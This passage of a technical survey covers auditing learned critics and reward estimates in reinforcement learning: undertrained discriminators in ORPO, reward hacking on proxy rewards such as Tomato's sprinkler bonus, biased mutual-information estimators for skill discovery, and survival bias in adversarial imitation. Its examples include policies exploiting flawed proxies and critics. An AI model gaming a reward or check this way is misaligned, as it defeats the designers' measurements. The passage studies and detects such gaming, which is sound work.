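Updating the discriminator in every round doesn't help much if each round has too few updates. Liu and colleagues found this in the original ORPO code. In Traffic, a simulation in which autonomous cars merge into human traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout the run. A discriminator that outputs d = 0 everywhere has a loss of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386, so this one did no better than chance.

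They gave the discriminator many more updates per round, and the Traffic loss then fell from about 1.4 to below 0.2 within each round. The JS bound converts these figures into divergences:

JS estimate = ln 2 − loss/2.

A critic loss of 1.386 gives a JS estimate of zero, and a loss of 0.2 gives 0.59 nats, not far below the maximum of 0.693. JS is at most ln 2 times total variation, so an estimate of 0.59 on new data would mean a total variation of at least 0.86, which is very large for a policy penalized for straying.

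But 0.2 is a training loss, and the discriminator made 200 passes over each batch of 40,000 steps, so it may have memorised them. The Traffic policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so a loss of 0.2 in the first round could come only from memorisation. Later rounds are harder to interpret. If the discriminator keeps its weights between rounds, a loss that returns to 1.4 on each new batch suggests that little of what it learned carries over. If it restarts from random weights, the loss would begin near 1.4 anyway. Scoring the discriminator on a few withheld trajectories in each round would show whether it is memorising.

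The flat loss in the original code is ambiguous too, because a policy that really stayed close to the reference would produce the same curve. The state-action pairs that the policies visited are evidence against that reading. Liu and colleagues measured the share of time that each final policy spent in pairs absent from the reference policy's samples. They compared ORPO with ORPO*, which differs only in training the discriminator for longer, and with their own method, Max-Min, which optimises for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. The environments included Tomato, a gridworld in which the agent waters plants and a flawed proxy reward gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, and Pandemic, which simulates lockdown decisions.

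| | Unseen pairs, Tomato | True reward, Tomato | True reward, Traffic | True reward, Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 5.96 | −1,004 | −12.01 |
| ORPO | 0.0250% | 9.10 | −666 | −12.84 |
| ORPO* | 0.0031% | 7.96 | −799 | −11.06 |
| Max-Min | 0.0010% | 8.24 | −750 | −11.01 |

Longer training cut visits to unseen pairs in Tomato by a factor of eight. In Pandemic, ORPO but not ORPO* ended with a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking.

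In Tomato and Traffic, though, ORPO* earned less true reward than ORPO. Liu and colleagues did not determine why, but the penalty weight λ may explain it. ORPO* kept ORPO's settings, including the λ that gave the best true reward with the undertrained discriminator. The same λ is more restrictive when the discriminator produces larger divergence estimates, so a fair comparison would tune λ again.

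The Traffic figures for unseen pairs are weaker evidence, since that environment is continuous and no pair recurs exactly. Liu and colleagues counted a pair as unseen if the discriminator's output diverged to infinity, which reflects the network's confidence more than anything a finite sample could establish. ORPO's share of unseen pairs ranged from 0.04% to 0.76% over nine penalty weights and did not fall steadily as the weight rose. Max-Min's ranged from zero to 0.035%. In Pandemic and the diabetes simulator, the same method found no unseen pairs for any policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have been undertrained there or unable to recognise rare events.

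Even a low share in Traffic didn't guarantee good behaviour. At seven of its nine settings, Max-Min earned less true reward than the reference policy.

None of this proves that ORPO's policy exploited its discriminator, which may have been weak from the start. Fresh critics would be easy to train here, because the auditor can run the reference policy as often as needed. Training the discriminator better during the run increased the run time from 5 hours to 10 for Traffic and from 7 hours to 37 for the diabetes simulator.

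### Replacing the critic with counts or probabilities

In environments with discrete states and actions, Liu and colleagues estimate the density ratio from counts instead of training a discriminator. They average the discounted visits to each state-action pair over sampled trajectories, then divide the new policy's average by the reference policy's. Tomato is one of these environments, and their list of discriminator settings omits it. The eightfold improvement there may therefore come from replacing a weak critic with counts rather than from training the critic for longer.

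Estimating divergence from counts avoids errors from a network's extrapolation, but random variation in the samples can bias the estimate. For two samples of 1,000 independent draws each from the same distribution over 100 equally likely pairs, the chi-squared estimate averages about 0.24, when the true value is zero. The auditor can measure this bias by comparing two samples from the reference policy.

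A count of zero is also a problem because it makes the estimated ratio infinite. If the reference policy visits a pair in one trajectory out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 trajectories will miss that pair about 90% of the time. Tomato's reference policy takes random actions 10% of the time, so some of its "unseen" pairs are probably just rare.

When a chatbot answers a single prompt, both policies' probabilities are available and no critic is needed. Laidlaw and colleagues average

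π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) + π_ref(a|s)/π(a|s) − 2

over the new policy's answers. The second ratio averages 1, so the expected value is chi-squared, and no answer can contribute a negative amount. The analogous sum e^d + e^(−d) − 2 would stop a discriminator's penalty from turning into a bonus, although it would still charge nothing wherever d is wrongly zero.

### When the divergence is right and the ranking is wrong

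Even with an accurate divergence estimate, a penalty can fail to protect the true reward, as in the gridworld comparison of safe, intended and exploiting policies in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The comparison covered four gridworlds with ten random seeds each. It used no critic, and the occupancy measures and observed returns came from 1,000 episodes per policy. The intended policy is the one trained on the true reward, and two inequalities determine whether any weight λ ranks it first.

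Let J be a policy's observed return and D its divergence from the safe policy, with subscripts S for safe, I for intended and E for exploiting. The intended policy beats the safe one if

λ < (J_I − J_S)/D_I,

and, when D_E is larger than D_I, it beats the exploiting one if

λ > (J_E − J_I)/(D_E − D_I).

Suppose the safe, intended and exploiting policies have returns of 1, 3 and 10, and the safe policy has zero divergence from the reference. If the intended policy's divergence D_I is 2 and the exploiting policy's divergence D_E is 12, any penalty weight λ between 0.7 and 1 makes the intended policy score highest. If D_E is only 5, λ would have to be both below 1 and above 2.33, so no weight makes the intended policy score highest.

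The table gives the percentage of seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The "softmax" policies choose actions with probabilities that rise with their predicted return. The "mostly greedy" policies take the action with the highest predicted return, except that they explore at random 5% of the time.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
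|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond stays at +1. The exploiting policy's return is then so high that a penalty large enough to outweigh it probably also rules out the intended policy. The results for Box Moving depend heavily on how the policies choose actions, because randomness changes which states they reach.

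The comparison covers only three fixed policies per seed, and training with a penalty might find a fourth policy that is better. The paper also uses the comparison to argue for a rival method. Sampling adds some error, which an exact occupancy calculation would remove in worlds this small.

The auditor can tell a fooled critic from an unsuitable divergence by putting better estimates into the two inequalities. Suppose the training critic's estimate is D_E = 5, so no weight seems to satisfy both. If fresh critics or an exact calculation give 12, the problem was the training critic's low estimate, and ORPO could work with a better critic. If the exact value is also 5, more critic training won't help, and the designers need a different divergence, a better proxy reward or a reference policy closer to the behaviour they want.

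## Rewards for raising mutual information

Skill discovery rewards a policy for raising an estimate of mutual information, whereas a divergence penalty rewards it for keeping a divergence estimate low. Designers use skill discovery when they have no task for the agent yet and want it to learn varied behaviours, called skills. At the start of each episode, the training code draws a label z, such as a number from 1 to 10, and gives it to the policy, which becomes π(a|s, z). A discriminator that sees the states but not the label then predicts z. The agent's reward is higher when the discriminator gives the correct label a higher probability, so the agent does well if each label produces recognisably different behaviour.

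Variational intrinsic control (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) and DIAYN (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, *Diversity is All You Need*, 2018) both work this way. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues explain in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) that VIC's discriminator takes the first and last states of an episode as input, while DIAYN's takes each state in turn. VIC also learns how often to draw each label, whereas DIAYN draws all K labels equally often. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran VIC on a simulated running robot, it soon used only a handful of labels, because it drew the more distinct skills more often, which gave them more training.

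### The lower bound

The mutual information between the label Z and the state S is

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(Z) + E[ln p(z|s)],

where H is entropy and p(z|s) is the true probability of label z given state s under the current policy. Nobody knows p(z|s), so the discriminator's output q(z|s) takes its place. The substitution costs

E[ln p(z|s)] − E[ln q(z|s)] = E_s[KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))] ≥ 0,

and therefore

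I(Z;S) ≥ H(Z) + E[ln q(z|s)].

The slack is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the discriminator's. With K equally likely labels, H(Z) is ln K, and the reward for one state is ln q(z|s) + ln K.

Suppose there are two skills. Skill 1 ends in the left of two cells 80% of the time, and skill 2 ends in the right one 80% of the time. The mutual information between skill and final cell is 0.193 nats. An overconfident discriminator that gives the likelier skill a probability of 0.99 produces an estimate of ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.99 + 0.2 ln 0.01 = −0.236 nats.

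On new rollouts, then, the discriminator's errors can only lower the estimate on average. In imitation, a fresh critic that scores higher than the training critic is a warning, but here it means that the logged value understated diversity. The warning sign here is a logged value well above the same discriminator's estimate on new rollouts.

Strouse and colleagues describe how the understatement discourages exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has no data there and predicts the skill poorly, so the agent earns little reward even if only one skill ever goes there. The agent therefore learns to stay where the discriminator is already accurate. Their remedy, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators and adds a bonus for disagreement, equal to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies. With two discriminators and two skills, the bonus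 is ln 2 if each assigns probability 1 to a different skill, and zero if both assign probability 1/2 to each skill. The bonus is not part of the mutual information, so an auditor should leave it out of the reported estimate.

### Noise from an undertrained discriminator

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analyse the same problem in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*. Let p be the true probability of the correct label and δ the discriminator's error, q − p. If the errors average zero, expanding the logarithm to second order gives

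average error in the reward ≈ −E[δ²]/(2p²).

With a typical error of 0.05, the reward is too low by 0.005 nats when p is 0.5 and by 0.125 nats when p is 0.1. The variance also grows as p shrinks, so noise is worst early in training and when there are many labels.

To see how much this matters, they used a task in which the agent moves a window of 4 × 4 pixels over a cluttered image and the discriminator names the digit. They took the discriminator from a converged run, froze it and let it reward a new policy, as a stand-in for a perfect one. (They call this "reward hacking", which in their paper means swapping in a better reward.) Policies trained this way learned faster and became more accurate. With the near-perfect discriminator, it hardly mattered whether the reward was the log probability, a simple right-or-wrong score or their own proposal,

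r = max(q(z|τ) − p(z), 0),

where τ is the trajectory. With an ordinary discriminator, learning fell behind under all three rewards, and least under the proposed one. The paper presents this gap as learning curves over three random seeds and does not reduce it to a number.

The new reward also helped in skill discovery. Using a single discriminator, it matched DISDAIN in a four-room gridworld with 128 labels. The agent learned to reach every accessible cell, whereas with a clipped log reward it mainly explored the first room.

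The swap is a sound test for digits but would not be for skills. A digit determines the image, and the policy never sees the label, so the correct probability of a digit given what the window has shown is the same for every policy. In skill discovery, the policy receives the label, and p(z|s) changes with each update. Label 3 may mean one room in the old run and another in the new run, so a frozen discriminator would only reward the new policy for copying the old assignment. Li and colleagues assume the noise behaves similarly across these problems, but they measured it only on digits.

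### Rewards that can overstate the truth

Strouse's and Li's teams both found that clipping the log reward at zero helped training, but clipping makes the reward a worse measurement because its average is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below the mutual information. Suppose the agent ignores two equally likely labels, and the discriminator gives one of them, chosen at random, a probability of 0.9. The mutual information is zero. The log reward averages −0.51 nats, but the clipped reward averages +0.29 nats.

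The linear reward corresponds to a chi-squared version of mutual information, and it can overstate this target even without clipping. If the true probabilities of two labels are 0.6 and 0.4, the correct average of q − p(z) is 0.02, but a discriminator that outputs 1 and 0 raises it to 0.10. To count skills, Li and colleagues went back to the unclipped log reward, which avoids both problems on new rollouts.

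A method can overstate mutual information even without a discriminator. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a strategy number from 1 to 5 in a language model's prompt and reward answers that are specific to that number. They compute the reward from the model's own probabilities. For each token (a word or part of one), they take the log of the ratio of its probability under the given number to its average probability under all five. The answer's reward is the sum of these logs, which they treat as an estimate of mutual information.

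But the average weights the five numbers equally at every token, even when earlier tokens have already revealed the number, so the expected sum is an upper bound on the mutual information. If one of two strategies always writes AAA and the other always writes BBB, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the sum is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. Longer answers would raise the sum further.

### Discriminators trained on old rollouts

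Samples from earlier policies cause a different error. Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2023) study the use of such samples in *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere*, where the label is a direction instead of a number from a list. They argue that each update improves the objective, assuming the discriminator is trained on the current policy's data. In practice, they trained it on samples from a buffer of up to two million steps, many of them from earlier policies.

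On a simulated four-legged robot, they then compared this with a discriminator trained only on the latest 100,000 steps. Training was less stable with only recent data, and the loss of the network that predicts future reward was more likely to climb. (They call this "critic loss", but the network is not a divergence critic.) They suggest a discriminator trained on recent data forgets what it learned earlier, which makes its output unstable.

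Old data may therefore be better for training, but it is poor for measuring the current policy. A discriminator fitted to old policies still gives a valid, though perhaps loose, lower bound on the current policy's mutual information if its scores are averaged over new rollouts. Averaging them over the buffer instead bounds the mutual information for a mixture of past policies. Suppose two skills used to end in different cells and now both end in a third. If half the buffer is from before the change, the mutual information in the buffer is 0.35 nats, while the current policy's is zero.

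The discriminator may also have memorised the buffer, in which case the estimate could be nearly 2.30 nats even if the policy ignores all ten labels. This is unlikely in this study because the discriminator received only the robot's position, but camera images would give it much more to memorise.

### Refitting, ceilings and exact counts

To check a run, the auditor follows the usual fresh-critic procedure, drawing new labels for the new rollouts. Repeating the procedure with the labels shuffled between rollouts should give an estimate of about zero or below.

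This table shows invented results for an audit with ten labels. The last column is the effective number of skills, a measure that Strouse and colleagues use. It equals e raised to the average reward in nats.

| Estimate | Nats | Effective skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training discriminator, stored rollouts | 2.10 | 8.2 |
| Training discriminator, new rollouts | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Fresh discriminator, new rollouts | 1.50 | 4.5 |
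| Fresh discriminator, coarse position only | 0.60 | 1.8 |

The fall from 2.10 to 1.20 comes from memorisation or from old policies' data. The fresh discriminator recovers 0.30 of that fall, so the training discriminator's bound was also loose.

Mutual information can't exceed the label's entropy, ln K, which is 2.30 nats for 10 labels and 4.85 for 128. For small K, this ceiling is usually far below the ln N limit on guaranteed estimates. The environment may impose a lower ceiling. In the four-room gridworld, the agent can end an episode in only 103 cells, so the mutual information between label and final cell is at most ln 103, or 4.63.

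An estimate above the ceiling of ln K is certainly wrong, but this check doesn't detect memorisation. Since q never exceeds 1, the log reward can't exceed ln K even on memorised rollouts. The check is more useful for finding errors in other estimators, such as the sum over tokens. Continuous labels have no such ceiling, but you can still test the estimator on jointly normal data with a known correlation.

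In a small gridworld the auditor can compute the answer. For each label, multiplying the starting distribution by the policy's transition matrix once per step gives the exact probability p(s|z) of ending in each cell. Then

I(Z;S) = (1/K) Σ_z Σ_s p(s|z) ln[p(s|z)/p(s)],

where p(s) is the average of p(s|z) over labels. Counting final cells in sampled rollouts is easier but biased upwards, by about (K − 1)(M − 1)/(2N) for N rollouts and M cells that all occur fairly often. With 10 labels, 103 cells and 10,000 rollouts, that is 0.046 nats even if the labels have no effect.

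DIAYN also has a known best solution on gridworlds. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it divides the cells evenly among the skills and that each skill spends equal time in each of its cells. A run with a reported value of ln K that does not divide the grid this way has not reached that solution.

### Skills that differ in ways that matter

An estimate of mutual information can be accurate and high even when the skills are useless. If ten skills make a robot stop at ten points one millimetre apart, and its sensors can resolve the points, the mutual information is 2.30 nats. It is still 2.30 nats if the points are a metre apart. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to distinguish two skills. Their method, DIAYN, also rewards random actions, because skills that act randomly must stay further apart to remain distinguishable.

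To test for this, the auditor can train the fresh discriminator on only the features that matter, such as position rounded to the nearest ten centimetres. Discarding information can't raise mutual information, so the result is also a lower bound on the full value. In the invented audit, these features account for 0.60 of the 1.50 nats.

Designers can build the same restriction into training. *VendiRL* (2025) writes the bound for any chosen function of the trajectory, and *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) gives each of several discriminators its own part of the robot's observations. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) explains that other methods replace mutual information with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which, unlike mutual information, depends on how far apart the skills are.

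Coverage provides a check that needs no discriminator. Imagawa and colleagues divided the floor into cells and counted how many the robot visited. One variant of their method also trained the policy on stored steps with new, randomly chosen labels. In that variant, the discriminator's loss fell, meaning that labels had become easier to predict, but the number of visited cells started to fall after about a million steps. Skills can become easier to tell apart while covering less ground, and the loss here was also averaged over old rollouts.

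Recent work on language models uses a different outside measure, answer accuracy. Shah and colleagues took five answers to each of 500 school mathematics problems, one per strategy, and checked whether at least one was right. Each figure below is for the best run evaluated.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | With mutual-information reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
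| Llama 3.1–8B | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

These results leave out runs that collapsed in training, often because the model had learned a different kind of gibberish for each strategy. Two Llama runs that differed only in learning rate ended with almost the same mutual-information reward, 6.33 and 6.35, but one was getting 67.3% of its training answers right and the other 1.0%. The scale of these logged rewards is unclear, so they can't be compared with ln 5.

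Even in successful runs, strategies could differ in trivial ways. Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens tended to reflect formatting or paraphrasing. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one strategy and in Chinese under another. They tried rewarding differences in meaning, using a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information on numerical summaries of the answers. With only 30 answers per problem, the estimate was noisy and often destabilised training.

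Accuracy measures whether the strategies are useful, but not whether the mutual-information estimate is right. To check the estimate, an auditor could train a new classifier to predict the strategy number from answers to unseen problems, then repeat the test after translating every answer into English and removing its formatting. If the classifier then does no better than chance, the strategies probably differ mainly in language and layout.

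## Adversarial imitation learning checked against the true task reward

Most test environments for imitation learning compute a true task reward, such as a point for every step that a robot stays upright. The policy trains only on the discriminator's output. Researchers keep the true reward out of training, as they do a held-out critic's output, and use it afterwards to measure how well the policy does the task.

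The check has three steps:

1. Train the policy on the discriminator's reward only, and save checkpoints.
2. At every checkpoint, run new episodes and compute the policy's return, which is the total true reward per episode. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, did this ten times per run with 50 episodes each time, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.
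3. Plot the return over training time, beside the average discriminator reward and the fresh critics' divergence estimates.

The discriminator reward is hard to interpret on its own because the discriminator keeps changing. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the discriminator reward per episode rose and then fell for three simulated walking and hopping robots, but their true return did not follow this pattern. The paper suggests that the discriminator became more accurate as the robots produced data close to the expert's. A fall in discriminator reward is therefore not good evidence that the policy got worse.

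### From total variation to return

Let p and q be the expert's and the policy's discounted occupancy measures, and let the true reward r lie between 0 and 1. A policy's discounted return J is its average reward over the occupancy measure, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

J(expert) − J(policy) = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ (p − q) r ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] Σ_(p>q) (p − q) = TV/(1 − γ).

The inequality holds because the sum is largest when r is 1 wherever the expert visits more often than the other policy does, and 0 everywhere else. Swapping the two policies gives the same limit in the other direction. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and a total variation of 0.05 limits the gap in return to 5.

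*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives this bound with an extra factor of 2R_max, because its rewards range from −R_max to R_max. It also gives a much weaker bound for JS, which limits the gap to √(2 JS)/(1 − γ) when rewards are between 0 and 1. A JS of 0.05 nats allows a gap of 32, and the JS must be at most 0.00125 nats to guarantee a gap of at most 5.

A critic gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so a low estimate guarantees nothing about the return. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives an extreme case in which the only available critics are constant functions, so the measured distance is always zero, however badly the policy performs.

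Xu and colleagues also show that a small measured distance guarantees a reward close to the expert's if the true reward is a weighted sum of critics from the class, plus a constant. For example, if the true reward is r = 2D₁ + D₂ + constant, where D₁ and D₂ are critics, the policy's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most three times the largest difference in average output that any critic in the class can find. A richer class is more likely to meet this condition, but its critics also memorise the training data more easily. On three simulated robots, a moderate gradient penalty on the discriminator gave better returns than a strong one or none, though the experiments used only three random seeds.

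Rearranging the inequality gives a test of the critics:

TV ≥ (1 − γ) |J(expert) − J(policy)|.

Here the true task reward serves as a critic that was not trained. In this hypothetical run, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the expert's return is 90.

| Checkpoint | TV bound, training critic | TV bound, fresh critics | True return | TV bound from return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.75 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.75 |
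| Middle | 0.30 | 0.45 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Final | 0.08 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.40 |

Between the middle and final checkpoints, both critic estimates fell while the policy got worse at the task. Ignoring sampling error, the final return implies a total variation of at least 0.40, so the fresh critics missed at least half of the difference too. For undiscounted returns over episodes of T steps, the auditor replaces 1/(1 − γ) with T and uses undiscounted occupancy measures. If rewards are on another scale, the auditor divides them by the width of their range.

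### Why a good return proves less

A large gap in return proves that the imitator behaves differently from the expert, but the two can also behave differently and earn equal returns. Suppose the expert in Ke and colleagues' driving example passes the obstacle equally often on each side, and the imitator always goes left. If both always arrive safely and on time, their returns are equal, yet the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is at least 0.5.

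A return above the expert's also shows that the policy differs from the expert, since an exact copy would average the expert's score of 1. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that a policy trained with Ho and Ermon's method, usually called GAIL, scored 1.44 on a small arcade game. That policy played better than the expert, so it can't have been a close imitation.

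### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

A policy can also earn a good return because of the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, whatever the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trace this to the sign of the reward. With D high for the expert's behaviour, three formulas are common:

- −ln(1 − D) is always positive.
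- ln D is always negative.
- ln D − ln(1 − D) can have either sign. It is known as the AIRL reward, after adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

When an episode ends early, the code usually counts all later reward as zero. An always-positive reward then favours prolonging the episode, and an always-negative one favours ending it. Orsini and colleagues note that the theory linking each reward formula to a divergence assumes equal-length episodes.

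Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The optimal discriminator between them outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With −ln(1 − D) as the reward, these steps earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's discounted return is 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78, while the looping policy's is 2.44. This is not critic exploitation, because the discriminator is already optimal and a fresh critic would assign the same rewards.

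To fix this, they treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator score it like any other state. In the example, the expert reaches the end sooner, so it spends more discounted time there. The best discriminator over discounted occupancy measures then gives the expert's path a total of 70.0 and the looping path 69.0, which restores the right order.

The AIRL reward has its own bias early in training. The discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained policy from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and the agent may learn to end its episodes quickly instead of imitating the expert.

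### The constant-reward control

An auditor can find out how much of a return comes from the reward formula by repeating the run with the discriminator's output fixed. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, so every step earned 0.693 under −ln(1 − D). The policy used no demonstrations, yet it reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning.

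One task required a simulated arm to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the same formula and no end-of-episode remedy, the agent completely failed to learn this from 600 human demonstrations.

Everything else in the control run should match the original, including the learning algorithm and the number of steps. If the reward can be positive or negative, the auditor runs one control with a positive constant and one with a negative constant. If the imitator scores 0.40 on the normalised scale and a control scores 0.33, there is little evidence that the policy learned anything from the discriminator.

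*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that isolate this bias. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should continue in the first and stop in the second. A learner whose reward formula is always positive can pass the first task without learning anything from the demonstrations, but it will tend to fail the second.

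Another option is to give all episodes the same length. According to the documentation for the software library imitation, people design termination conditions by hand for each environment, so the conditions reveal a lot about the reward. Evaluations with variable-length episodes can therefore be deeply misleading, according to the same documentation.

### Discriminators that use task-irrelevant features

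A discriminator can also recognise the expert by features unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. The hidden reward was 1 for every step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

In one task the arm lifted a red block. A second version added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The discriminator learned the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations and used them to recognise the expert perfectly. Since the agent can't control where the blocks start, a reward based on their positions can't teach it to lift.

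The proposed remedy, TRAIL, takes the first ten frames of expert and agent episodes, before any task behaviour has begun, and penalises the discriminator whenever it can tell the two sets apart. The comparison method was GAIL with an improvement that TRAIL also uses, which is to end episodes early once the agent seems to be succeeding, so that successful behaviour remains a sign of the expert. The table gives approximate returns, each the best average reached in the first 12 hours of training. "Distortion" means random changes to the images' colours, cropping and rotation, to make memorising harder.

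| Method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, early stopping, distortion | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL, distortion | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL, early stopping, no distortion | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL, no distortion | 165 | 10 |

Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations that they did not use for training. GAIL's discriminator gave the training demonstrations scores close to 1 but scored the new ones below 0.5, as if they came from the agent. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores. In the second test, they started training episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer identified the expert. GAIL then did much better, even though the evaluation still used ordinary starting positions.

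In a third experiment, Żołna and colleagues tested how well an agent can do with an uninformative discriminator by fixing the reward at 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. The agent could still learn because it replayed the demonstrations alongside its own experience. With the red block alone it earned about half of TRAIL's return, but with the extra blocks its return was below 5. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method by Reddy and colleagues that used the same fixed rewards and performed competitively at imitation. However, when the agent succeeds, its expert-like steps still earn 0, which can destabilise learning so badly that training has to stop early.

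Some task-irrelevant differences between the expert and the agent are real, not memorised by the critic. When the expert's gripper had a different colour from the agent's, TRAIL still lifted the block and earned more reward than the expert. A fresh critic trained on the full images could separate any policy from that expert by colour alone, and its estimate of total variation would be near 1. The return bound would then allow almost any gap in return. An auditor should mask such features before training fresh critics, and report that the verdict covers only the remaining features.

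### Which design choices mattered

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying more than 50 design choices, and checked the results against the true reward. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and lasted longer when the agent behaved better. On those tasks, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas, but its advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added the end-of-episode remedy. This supports Kostrikov and colleagues' view that survival bias had produced much of the apparent imitation.

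Scaling the inputs to a standard range often affected returns more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did nearly as well. On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator needed no explicit regularisation. Without regularisation inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was one to three hundred times lower than the policy's.

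The results changed when the demonstrations came from people. Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from both a trained agent and a human operator for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

| | Trained agent's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | AIRL | −ln(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | Usually better with actions | Better without actions |
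| Discriminator's size | Mattered little | Smaller was better |
| Regularisation | Helped less | Helped more |

They suggest that the agent could not match the human data exactly because the human operators decided when to stop, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The AIRL reward corresponds to a KL divergence, which puts an unlimited penalty on states the expert never visits, whereas the reward −ln(1 − D) corresponds to the JS divergence, which is bounded. They caution that two tasks are too few for general conclusions.

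A low return on the hidden reward is also weaker evidence of poor imitation for the human data, because a policy that copied the operators faithfully would have received less reward. The reward in the door task was highest when the door was fully open, but an operator might have stopped slightly earlier, and some hammer demonstrations had low returns.

### A reward formula found by search

Recent work still uses the same check. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* replaced hand-derived reward formulas with a search. A language model combined and altered existing formulas, and each candidate then trained a policy. The search ranked 200 candidates by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's demonstrations, which it computed without a trained critic. The winner, called Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), is

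r(x) = ½ sigmoid(x) [tanh(x) + 1],

where x is the discriminator's estimate of the log density ratio, ln(p/q). On the arcade game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%.

DAIL's reward is always positive, and episode lengths varied in the arcade games. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* attributes AIRL's poor results in those games to agents ending episodes early, which is another instance of the sign bias. DAIL's advantage over AIRL there may therefore come partly from the sign of its reward. On simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, where the sign can't affect episode length, DAIL had a higher mean return than AIRL but a slightly lower median. The main comparison did not include a constant-reward control.

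The sign of DAIL's reward alone can't explain its advantage over GAIL, because GAIL's reward is also positive. The paper attributes the advantage to GAIL rewarding poor behaviour too highly. At x = −2, which it associates with a nearly random policy, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at x = 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%. However, across three games and five regularisation settings for the discriminator, DAIL had the higher average return in three settings and GAIL in two. DAIL's formula also doesn't correspond to any valid divergence of the usual family, so a rise in its reward doesn't guarantee a fall in one.

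*SD2AIL* (2025) adds demonstrations generated by a diffusion model to the expert's own, so the training critic compares the policy with a mixture of real and synthetic behaviour. An audit of imitation should train fresh critics to compare the policy with withheld real demonstrations only. The true reward would help show whether the policy had learned something wrong from the synthetic ones.

### When the task has no true reward

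Outside benchmarks, people often turn to imitation because nobody can write the reward down. Three substitutes can do part of its work:

- Success labels. Someone defines success in advance, and a person or a sensor records whether each episode achieved it. If the expert succeeds in 95% of episodes and the policy in 60%, the total variation between their trajectories is at least 0.35, by the same argument as for returns. Labels don't distinguish a careful success from a reckless one.
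- Human ratings. Raters score recordings of the expert and the policy in random order without knowing which is which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in average rating is again a lower bound on total variation. Raters are expensive and may miss differences too small to see.
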